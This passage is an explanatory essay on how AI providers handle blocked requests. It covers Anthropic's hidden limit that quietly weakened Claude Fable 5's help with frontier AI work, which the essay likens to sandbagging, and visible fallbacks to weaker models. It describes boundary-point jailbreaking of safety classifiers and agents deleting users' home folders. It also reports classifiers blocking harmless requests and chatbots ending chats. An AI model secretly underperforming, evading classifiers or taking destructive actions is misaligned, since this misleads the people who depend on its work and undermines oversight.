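Some mistakes are also difficult to undo. OpenAI warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can lead an agent to delete data, and it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to preserve changes users make while it works. A user who chose the model partly for that caution could not assume that its replacement had the same training. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a few cases in which GPT-5.6 had mistakenly deleted users' home folders, mostly when it ran without the usual protections. Those cases did not involve rerouting, but they show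 how much a user can lose from one mistake by an agent.

Switching models may nevertheless have reduced performance only slightly on average. When OpenAI asked the models to reproduce real changes to its own code, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking. No published experiment appears to have replaced an agent's model partway through a task and measured the result, so the size of the harm is unknown. An agent that stops with an error avoids building on a weaker model's decisions, but Marek would then have woken up to an unfinished job. Which outcome is worse depends on the task, and users can choose between them only if Codex tells them about the switch.

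## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people build advanced language models, and it did not notify users when the safeguard was active. Four months earlier, Codex users who turned on detailed logs could find the name of the model that had taken over from GPT-5.3-Codex. Such a log would not have shown Anthropic's limit, because no other model took over. AI researchers protested, and late on 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

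### A fourth category on page 13

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards. In the launch post, Anthropic listed three areas that its new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests in those areas instead, and Anthropic promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs".

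Anthropic also limited Fable 5 in a fourth area, AI development, which the launch post did not mention. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out that Anthropic disclosed this limit on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, reproduces the original. The limit applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Anthropic's examples were systems for a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, software that spreads training over many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic wrote that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model" and that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

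The essay is right to call the launch post misleading. Someone who read the list of three areas and the promise beside it would have concluded that every new limit came with a notice.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and expected this to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If Anthropic measured traffic in requests, and these organisations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average number of requests, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests. The share would have been smaller if they were unusually heavy users. Anthropic did not estimate how much worse the affected answers would be.

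### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples, without specifying which it used for which requests.

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model reads. The service could, for instance, add an instruction to give only general advice, which the user would never see.
- **Steering vectors** act on the model while it is working. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a topic or a trait. Adding or subtracting the pattern while the model writes makes the trait stronger or weaker. The user's prompt and the model's stored numbers stay the same.
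- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** is a cheap form of extra training. The provider leaves the model's billions of learned numbers alone and trains a small additional set, which it can switch on for selected requests. A set trained on mediocre engineering answers would make the model a more mediocre engineer.

Weakening one skill without disturbing others is hard. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls "apparent distress" in the model. The launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguard. Anthropic also expected "minimal behavioral impact" outside frontier development, but the original passage included no test of this.

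Some news reports described the mechanism wrongly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would "default to a less capable model", and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described requests being quietly rerouted to a lesser one. In the system card, Anthropic had explicitly ruled out switching models. ChatGPT users discovered OpenAI's safety routing because another model's name appeared in the technical data. Users could not have detected Fable 5's limit that way, because Fable 5 itself would have produced the weakened replies.

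### Why Anthropic wanted the limit

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued in the system card that a technical safeguard would also work against "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Anthropic's safety reason for the limits came from a Risk Report it had published in February. In the report, Anthropic worried that it might be helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. But it also wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall, since faster progress leaves less time to study and regulate models but could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It listed distillation, leaks of its methods, and the investment its success attracts as ways it might help rivals, but it did not list customers'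 use of Claude as an engineer.

By June Anthropic had added that recent models could speed up their own development. The same system card concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's senior researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. These findings are in slight tension with the claim, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but they don't contradict it, because a model can save a rival's engineers a lot of time without replacing any of them.

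After the protest, Anthropic gave national security as a reason for the limit, which the original passage had not mentioned. In a statement to Fortune that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, the company said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their own chips. This reason fits the original examples, which included chip design. It doesn't explain why the limit also covered researchers in allied countries, unless Anthropic could not reliably tell them apart from adversaries. That may well be true, since an adversary can open an account under a false name.

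### The argument for hiding it

Mowshowitz thinks the secrecy was a serious mistake but explains its purpose. A visible downgrade shows users what the classifier catches, so someone trying to evade it can rephrase a request until the notice stops appearing. To compensate, the provider has to make the classifier much broader, and it then catches many more innocent people.

People trying to evade a classifier can automate the search for prompts that get past it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK's AI Security Institute called boundary-point jailbreaking, which repeatedly alters a prompt based on whether the classifier flagged the last version. The method found prompts that worked generally against Anthropic's classifiers. It needs a clear yes or no after each attempt, which a slightly worse answer does not provide.

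Anthropic gave a similar explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones "can be targeted more narrowly". By this account, hiding the safeguards let the company release the model sooner, with few false alarms.

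*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* observes that if secrecy works so well, it is odd that Anthropic did not use it against hackers and makers of biological weapons. One possible explanation is that a weakened reply still contains some help. Anthropic could tolerate giving a rival lab mediocre engineering advice, but would want to give a weapon maker no help at all.

Hiding the limits might also have worked poorly against the labs Anthropic was most worried about. One commenter on the essay expected a state-backed team to work out the pattern within hours, and another replied that people who had never seen the model at full strength might not recognise a weakened answer. But much of AI engineering has measurable results, such as the speed of a training run. A large lab, unlike a doctoral student, could afford to give Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 hundreds of such tasks, disguise some of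 them as ordinary programming, and look for the ones where Fable 5's advantage disappeared.

### Research nobody could check

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that conflicts with Anthropic's goals. "Corrupts" is stronger than Anthropic's wording in the system card, which described limited effectiveness and did not say the model would insert errors. But less effective help can still spoil an experiment.

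Suppose a student named Ines wants to compare a new way of training small language models with the standard one, and asks Fable 5 to write the code for both. The classifier mislabels the request about the new method as frontier development. The code for that method runs without errors but wastes half its computing time, so the model trained with it learns less before the deadline. Ines concludes that the new method doesn't work. Her supervisor reruns the code and gets the same result. If Fable 5 had visibly refused, Ines would have lost an afternoon and written the code some other way.

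Such a mistake was plausible because the boundary of the restricted area was unclear. Safety researchers also train models and study their inner workings. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that its author asked many friends in the field whether their work would trigger the limit. Almost none could tell, and they were reluctant to use Fable 5 as a result. Understanding AI reports a related worry that academics could not benchmark the model because they would not know whether they were testing it at full strength.

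None of these critics documented a case where the limit harmed someone's work. That is weak evidence that it harmed nobody's, because users could not see the limit and it was in force only briefly.

### Suspicion far beyond the 0.03%

Mowshowitz argues that the secrecy affected many more people than the safeguard did. Suppose the limit weakened 0.03% of requests but people worried about 3%. In a million requests, users would doubt 30,000 answers, of which at most 300 were weakened, so at least 99% of the suspicions would be wrong. Mowshowitz would prefer a visible classifier that triggered ten times as often, on 3,000 requests in a million, because users would then have no reason to suspect the other 997,000. The 3% is hypothetical, but the reasoning holds as long as people suspect far more answers than the safeguard affects, which is likely when any poor answer about machine learning could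 be deliberate.

A hidden limit also prevents users from reporting mistakes. On 10 June a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and one of the visible classifiers moved the question to Opus 4.8. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 answered it normally. The article does not show that a complaint led to the change, but a user could see the switch and report it. If the hidden safeguard had made a similar mistake, the user would have got a weaker answer and blamed the model. Anthropic could also have widened the hidden category later without outsiders noticing.

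A commenter on the essay describes being moved to Opus 4.8, after the reversal, while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine learning paper. The work was so good that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that even an expert may be unable to spot a weaker answer.

### A company restraining its rivals

Nathan Lambert, who researches and builds open models, thought the policy had more to do with Anthropic's market position than with safety, and called it "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment" in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes a similar point about power. If these models really speed up AI development, a company that keeps the full version for itself makes it harder for other labs, universities and open-source developers to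 catch up. Anthropic did keep the full version for itself, and the system card includes examples of Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 for their own research.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse policy in a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. He argued that the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier work but everyone else should be able to, so that the frontier could not advance "by definition". This would be true only while the others were catching up. A rival that was already close could use the model to build a better one and so advance the frontier. Still, Howard's proposal exposes a weakness in Anthropic's safety argument, because a company worried about the overall pace of AI development would have reason to limit its own use too.

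Mowshowitz defends the restriction itself. He argues that it is reasonable for a company not to want its product used to build competing products, and that customers lost nothing they had before, since Opus 4.8 remained available. He also argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 to the public at all without a way to restrict it. This is a good answer to the complaint that the restriction was unfair, but it does not justify calling a commercial restriction a safety measure. Anthropic may have had both commercial and safety motives, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

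### The apology and what stayed restricted

By 10 June the research firm SemiAnalysis and others were calling the policy "secret sabotage", a phrase that The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) repeats. Anthropic reversed the policy late that evening. It apologised and told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In a longer post for developers, it wrote, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

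Requests about frontier AI development would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology already did, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card and listed the change in a public changelog.

The restricted subjects were still training systems for frontier models and the design of AI chips. The safeguard probably affected more people than before, because Anthropic had originally kept it secret partly to keep it narrow. In the revised card, Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized the classifiers' coverage over their precision to launch sooner, and said it would work to reduce the mistakes.

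### Why the secrecy caused more anger than the restriction

Anthropic's visible safeguards affected far more people than the hidden one. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8, while the hidden limit affected perhaps 0.03% of requests. Users complained about the switches too, but Lambert found them merely frustrating and said Anthropic was within its rights. Lambert called the hidden limit "appalling" and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research as well.

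The comparison is imperfect because the hidden limit targeted AI researchers, who were also the loudest voices discussing the release online. They might have protested more against a visible limit on their own work than they did against limits on biologists. But there are good reasons to think the secrecy made the protest worse. A customer who sees a refusal can use another product, while one who doesn't know about a limit keeps paying for and relying on work that the provider has deliberately made worse. People working in other areas also can't be sure that the limit doesn't affect them.

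The hidden limits also resembled "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability while appearing to try. AI safety researchers test for this behavior and try to prevent it. In the system card, Anthropic itself assesses the risk of its model secretly undermining research at other AI developers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that a user would see much the same thing whether the model was acting on its own aims or the company's.

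Mowshowitz replies that every AI company suppresses some outputs invisibly, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. They do, but such training usually affects everyone who asks the same question, so outsiders can discover it by testing. The hidden safeguard instead depended on a classifier's prediction of a request's purpose, and the affected answers were designed to look ordinary.

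Critics were divided after Anthropic removed the secrecy. Mowshowitz and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, considered the matter mostly settled. Ball had called the original plan "shockingly hostile" but, in Mowshowitz's account, regarded the remaining safeguards as crude and necessary. Willison had objected to both the secrecy and the restriction, and wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* also criticises both. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust, and the complaint about protecting a competitive lead still applied. Howard's proposal was about who should have access, which a notice did not address.

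On 12 June, two days after the apology, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 altogether. That left little time to see whether the visible version would satisfy researchers in general.

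## Claude's labelled switch to a less capable model

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, it kept the visible switch to a less capable model, a design that Anthropic had extended to AI development work in June. The company has kept it for Fable 5.2, released in November, and also uses it for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

### From a flagged message to a labelled reply

If a safety classifier blocks a message to Fable 5.2 in Claude's own apps, the app reruns the request on an Opus model in the same chat. It shows a notice of the switch, labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, and keeps that model selected until the user changes it back. This works the same way on the web, on phones and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

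In Claude, one blocked question can leave a user on a weaker model for hours, whereas ChatGPT's safety router switched models for one message at a time. A Claude user who misses the notice will keep getting answers from Opus to questions that Fable would have handled.

Switching back may not last, either. Anthropic warns that the blocked request can trigger another switch while it is still in the chat.

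A chat can also switch to a less capable model more than once, because the replacement model has its own classifiers. If a user asks Fable 5.2 about toxicology, the chat may switch to Opus 5. If they later ask for help with a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system), the chat may switch again, to Opus 4.8. That model can also block a request, and the user then has to change or abandon it.

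### Where each subject goes

The routes below come from Anthropic's help article on Fable models and from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Subject of the blocked request | From Fable 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as malware, exploits and penetration testing | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
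| A narrow set of work on frontier language models, such as low-level code for some AI chips | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Blocked, no fallback | Blocked, no fallback |

Anthropic lets the replacement answer because it would be less useful to someone building a weapon or attacking a network. The choice of replacement depends on the subject for the same reason. Opus 5 is weaker than Fable at long biological research projects, so it can answer the biology questions. Anthropic restricts Opus 5's hacking skills as well, so hacking requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

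The last row has changed since the launch. In June, Anthropic planned to send suspected distillation to Opus 4.8 along with everything else. It now blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy of the model. Users can still ask Claude to explain an answer.

### What the notice leaves out

Users can see from the notice that a switch happened, but Anthropic does not promise to identify the words that caused it. The cause may be in a file or a saved memory rather than in the user's message.

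Suppose a solicitor named Amira uploads a 90-page inspection report on a laboratory and asks Fable 5.2 to list the dates in it. A passage on page 61 about growing a virus triggers the biology classifier, so Opus 5 makes the list instead. Amira asked only about dates, so she may well conclude that the system is broken. If a note in Claude's memory had been the cause, she might have seen the same switch in several unrelated chats without finding out why.

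API customers get slightly more information. The response usually includes a category and a one-sentence explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Both fields are empty when a block fits none of the named categories. Even when filled in, they don't show whether the trigger was in the user's question or in a document.

There is a reasonable case for withholding the exact words that triggered a switch, because they would show an attacker where the classifier's threshold lies. Anthropic made that argument for hiding the AI development limit in June. It is much weaker against a notice such as "The switch was caused by an attached file." Amira could then have checked the report or ignored the switch, and an attacker who had written the file would have learned little. A classifier that scores the whole conversation at once may not show which part raised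 the score, but Anthropic does not give that reason on its help pages.

The switch may depend on the user's account as well as the message. Anthropic writes that its work on the Opus classifiers includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals". If so, two people could send the same message and get answers from different models.

### Turning the switch off

Users can turn off "Switch models when a message is flagged" in the settings. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable again or send it unchanged to a weaker model. Turning the setting off does not weaken the classifiers.

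Anthropic turns automatic switching on by default. This suits someone with a quick question, who would probably prefer a good answer from Opus to a dialogue box. It works less well for long agent tasks, where a weaker model's mistake can spread, as it did in Marek's booking system.

Jobs that involve several agents are harder to follow. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers on Anthropic's site, explains that when one subagent in Claude Code hits a block, only that subagent moves to Opus, and the rest of the session continues on Fable. This limits the effect of the switch, but one part of a finished project may be weaker than the rest. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and few people would check which model each one used.

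### What the operator's customers see

On the API, the model switches only if the operator has set this up. The block arrives as a normal response, which is empty if the block came before any output. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warns developers that the API supplies no message for the user and that they must write one. An operator that overlooks this may show customers a blank reply, and its error monitoring won't catch the problem because the request technically succeeded.

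Operators also have to request fallback every time their software calls the model, as there is no account-wide setting. A developer might add it to the main chat window but forget the "try again" button, so retrying a message that needs a fallback would produce a refusal. If the replacement model is overloaded, the operator still gets the refusal, so an app may refuse more often at busy times.

When a fallback works, the response includes the name of the model that answered and marks where the switch happened. Anthropic calls these fallbacks visible, but an end user sees only what the operator displays. A tutoring company could label each switched reply, as Claude's own apps do, or present every answer under its own brand.

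An operator that intends to tell users about every switched reply can still miss some. When the system sends later messages straight to the replacement model, the replies lack the handover marker because no model declined those messages. An app that checks only for the marker will show a notice for the first switched reply but not for the later ones. Each response still includes the model's name, so the developer has to check that too.

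If a classifier interrupts Fable's reply while the app is displaying it word by word, Opus continues from the text already on the screen. Unless the operator shows where the switch happened, the reader sees the two parts as one continuous answer.

The operator's own instructions can also cause blocks. Some developers tell a model to write out its reasoning before each answer, or to fill in a "reasoning" field in its output, and this can trigger the classifier that detects attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. The customer can then be blocked without having typed anything suspicious, and cannot see the instruction that caused it.

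People who test models also need to know about fallbacks, since a score for Fable may partly reflect answers from Opus. Inspect, a free testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model produced each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains.

### What a blocked request costs

Anthropic charges for each attempt separately. For example, suppose a request has 20,000 tokens of input and gets a full reply of 1,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the input costs 16 cents and the reply 4 cents. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each cost $5 and $25 per million, according to Finout (2026), so on either model the input costs 10 cents and the reply 2.5 cents. The table assumes that all the models count tokens the same way and that no input is cached (stored from an earlier turn at a lower price).

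| What happens | Charge for Fable 5.2 | Charge for Opus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | 20 cents | None | 20 cents |
| Cyber block before any output, then Opus 4.8 answers | None | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Biology block before any output, then Opus 5 answers | 16 cents | 12.5 cents | 28.5 cents |
| Block in either subject after 500 tokens, then Opus starts again | 18 cents | 12.5 cents | 30.5 cents |
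| Attempt to extract reasoning, blocked before any output | 16 cents | None | 16 cents |

The customer with the blocked biology question therefore pays about 43% more than if Fable had answered, and gets the weaker model's reply. In the fourth row, the customer asked for the reply in one piece, so the API discards Fable's first 500 tokens and Opus starts over. The customer still pays 2 cents for the discarded text, which they never receive.

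Bricken and colleagues told developers in June that requests blocked before any output were free. By September Anthropic was charging for them in three categories: biology, frontier AI development and the extraction of reasoning. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, where someone may send thousands of versions of a request to see what gets through. It chose these categories because they have its lowest false positive rates, but it hasn't published the rates.

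The charge is badly matched to that purpose. An attacker's test message of 500 tokens costs 0.4 cents, while a biologist who uploads 100,000 tokens of research papers and hits a block pays 80 cents. Anthropic uses "false positive" for a block on something outside the area it wants to restrict, and professional virology is inside that area. A vaccine researcher who asks an honest question can therefore be charged for a block that Anthropic counts as correct.

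Anthropic does protect customers from a larger expense. Most of the input in a long conversation is cached, but each model has its own cache, so a switch would normally mean paying to store the whole history again. For 200,000 tokens on Opus 5, that would cost at least $1.25, based on the multipliers in Bricken and colleagues' guide. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that reduces the charge to what the customer would have paid if the whole chat had been on Opus, which is about 10 cents here. The refund is automatic with Anthropic's own fallback tools, but developers who write their own tools must claim it within five minutes.

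### How often the classifiers are wrong

Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. That figure includes both justified blocks and mistakes, and it is an average over all users. The security testing company CovertSwarm objected in its piece *Claude Fable 5*, "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 for his routine incident response and basic forensics work. Lee was describing first impressions, but Anthropic still warns in its help article that people doing routine security tasks should expect high fallback rates.

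Anthropic knowingly accepted many of the mistakes. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that it also catches slightly disguised attacks. Fable 5 had a wider margin than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic widened it again with the classifier it added before the July return, and acknowledged that this classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

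The broadest block was on biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions going to Opus, so Understanding AI was switched to Opus when it asked "What is protein?" Intent is hard to judge in biology because legitimate research can involve studying how toxins work. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for instance, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic argues that building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

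Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier on 7 August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch, asked internal and outside experts to comment, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer switches. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic advised against using Fable for professional biology or drug development.

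If the new classifier still catches what Anthropic wants it to catch, about 85% of biology fallbacks under the old one were unnecessary by the company's later standard. That is a serious drawback of an early release, though the affected users got an answer from Opus and knew which model had written it.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber classifiers. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop came from a new policy of letting Fable search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The comparison is also with the previous safeguards, which Anthropic had made stricter in July, so the figure does not measure the improvement since June.

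These percentages show improvement from a starting point that only Anthropic knows, so none of them is a false-positive rate. Readers could calculate that rate only if Anthropic said how many harmless requests it checked and how many of them it blocked.

Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. This five-point gap is large for a test of general coding, although the test may include more security work than most programmers do. On a test of scientific research, the newer Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

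### Verification for security and biology professionals

Professionals whose work the classifiers keep interrupting can apply for fewer restrictions. Approved applicants get access to Mythos 5.2, which costs the same as Fable, and to versions of the Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards, but the restrictions on Fable itself remain. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels.

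| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

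Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. A freelance researcher who passes can use Anthropic's strongest model for defensive work, whereas OpenAI's equivalent programme keeps its standard safeguards on for individuals using its newest general models. From 15 December 2026, even organisations with Defense Access must use phishing-resistant sign-in and give up long-lived API keys.

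Anthropic states in its help article on Opus models that the programme does not cover Opus 5.5, but the programme's own page, which Anthropic updated in October, lists that model. Someone who has just hit a block may therefore get the wrong idea of what is available.

Biologists waited longer for access. At launch Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers could join an access programme "in the coming weeks", but it did not report the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, until September. In the meantime it had advertised the model's scientific ability. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* presented Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, yet the drug-design results in the launch post came from Mythos 5, which the public could not use. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude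 Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the life sciences programme as recently expanded. The programme serves verified organisations, so a student or independent biologist without one may still be unable to apply.

Users who have paid or been approved can still have their sessions interrupted. Anthropic warns members of the cyber programme that the classifiers may still block work their level allows. Approval covers only organisations' security work on their own systems. They need separate permission to serve customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

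## Chatbots that end the conversation themselves

When a classifier blocks a question to Claude Fable 5.2, the user usually gets a weaker answer and the conversation continues. Some chatbots can end the conversation instead. Microsoft's Bing Chat began doing this in February 2023, after users published its strange and hostile replies. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models a way to end chats, mainly in case abuse could harm the models.

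### Bing Chat's limits and sudden endings

Bing Chat, a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, ran on OpenAI's technology. Just over a week after its launch, Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that the chatbot was giving emotional answers and that Microsoft was considering limits on conversation length.

Microsoft introduced limits on Bing Chat conversations on 17 February 2023. Users were allowed five turns per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). A turn was one question and one reply. Microsoft argued that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations ran long (Tom's Guide, *Bing with ChatGPT is getting limited to just 5 questions per session*). After the fifth turn, the chatbot thanked the user, wrote "I've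 reached my limit" and asked them to press "New topic" (*Microsoft's Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day*). The next session started without the old transcript because Microsoft believed that too much context confused the model, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023).

The turn limit applied to friendly and hostile users alike, but Bing could also end a chat because of its content. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. An automated classifier could stop the chat, or the model could follow an instruction in its system prompt. Users posted one copy of the prompt in February 2023 and another in April. The February copy included an instruction to "disengage gracefully" when the chatbot detected adversarial behaviour. The April copy, which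 the person who posted it called approximate, included an instruction to "stop responding and end the conversation" in moments of confrontation, stress or tension.

The endings were often hard to understand. On 22 February, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About ‘Feelings’* (2023) reported that Bing ended chats after prompts that mentioned feelings or "Sydney", Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot. In the exchange, which The Business Standard reprinted, the reporter clicked on a question Bing had suggested, "How do you feel about being a search engine?" Bing replied, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." When the reporter asked whether they had said something wrong, Bing sent several blank replies. A writer for the small technology blog TechTout complained of getting only the same apology since the day before.

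Microsoft acknowledged in a follow-up post that many users had asked for longer chats. Five days after setting the limits, it raised them to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. The limits rose to 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March, Digital Trends (2023) reported, and to 20 and 200 by 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

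Even after Microsoft raised the turn limits, users were still complaining in April that Bing ended conversations for no clear reason. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft had Bing end chats mainly to avoid controversial replies. Users who reached the turn limit knew why the chat had stopped and what to do next, whereas the Bloomberg reporter got an apology that mentioned no rule and attributed the decision to the chatbot's own preference.

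### The tool that closes a Claude chat

On 15 August 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 could end chats in its consumer apps. Claude does this with a tool called "end_conversation". A tool is a function that the app describes to the model in its instructions. To use this one, Claude writes a structured request instead of ordinary text, and the app then stops accepting messages in that chat.

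According to Anthropic, Claude may end a chat if the user asks it to, or if the user persists with harmful requests or abuse after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation and no hope of a productive exchange remains. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues found in Opus 4's prompt also require Claude to give an explicit warning first. A user who asks to end the chat must also confirm that they understand the ending is permanent.

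Anthropic tells Claude not to use the tool when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions in the prompt are broader and rule out using it in any case of potential self-harm, suicide, violence or mental health crisis.

After Claude ends a chat, the user sees the line "Claude has ended this chat" and buttons to start a new chat or give feedback. Their other conversations are unaffected. They can also edit and resend one of their earlier messages in the closed chat, which starts a new branch from that point. Anthropic allows this so that users don't lose long and valuable conversations, but it also lets an abusive user go back to just before the ending and continue with most of the same transcript in the model's context.

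Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, even when they discussed very controversial subjects. A reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). One attempt is little evidence, but the result is consistent with Anthropic reserving the feature for extreme cases.

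### What Anthropic's welfare tests found

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic studied the model's stated preferences and behaviour for signs of what might matter to its welfare. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 strongly preferred not to take on harmful tasks and showed "a pattern of apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content, such as sexual material involving children or help with terrorism. It also reported that the model tended to end harmful conversations in simulations where it could leave. These behaviours appeared mostly when users persisted after repeated refusals.

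The announcement gives no rates, so readers cannot tell how strong the tendencies were. Training could also explain the findings, since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of request, and a model with no inner life could learn to write distressed-sounding text and to leave. The tests are decent evidence that Opus 4 consistently avoided such conversations, but they cannot show that it suffered in them, and Anthropic does not claim that they do. The company says it is "highly uncertain" about whether Claude has any moral status, and calls the feature an ongoing experiment.

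### Which models can end a chat now

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic published in January 2026, says that "some Claude models" can end conversations with abusive users in claude.ai, but it does not name the models. Anthropic gave no usage figures in its original announcement of the feature and does not appear to have published any since.

The published system prompts are not a reliable guide either. Fable 5's prompt named the tool and instructed Claude to give "a single warning" before ending a chat with someone abusive or unkind. Willison compared this prompt with Fable 5.1's in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) and found that the passage had been removed. The new text instructed Claude to stay helpful and keep its self-respect. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, its reply said it had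 the tool and gave rules much like those of 2025, with several attempts at redirection before any warning. According to the reply, the rules were in another part of its instructions, which Anthropic does not publish.

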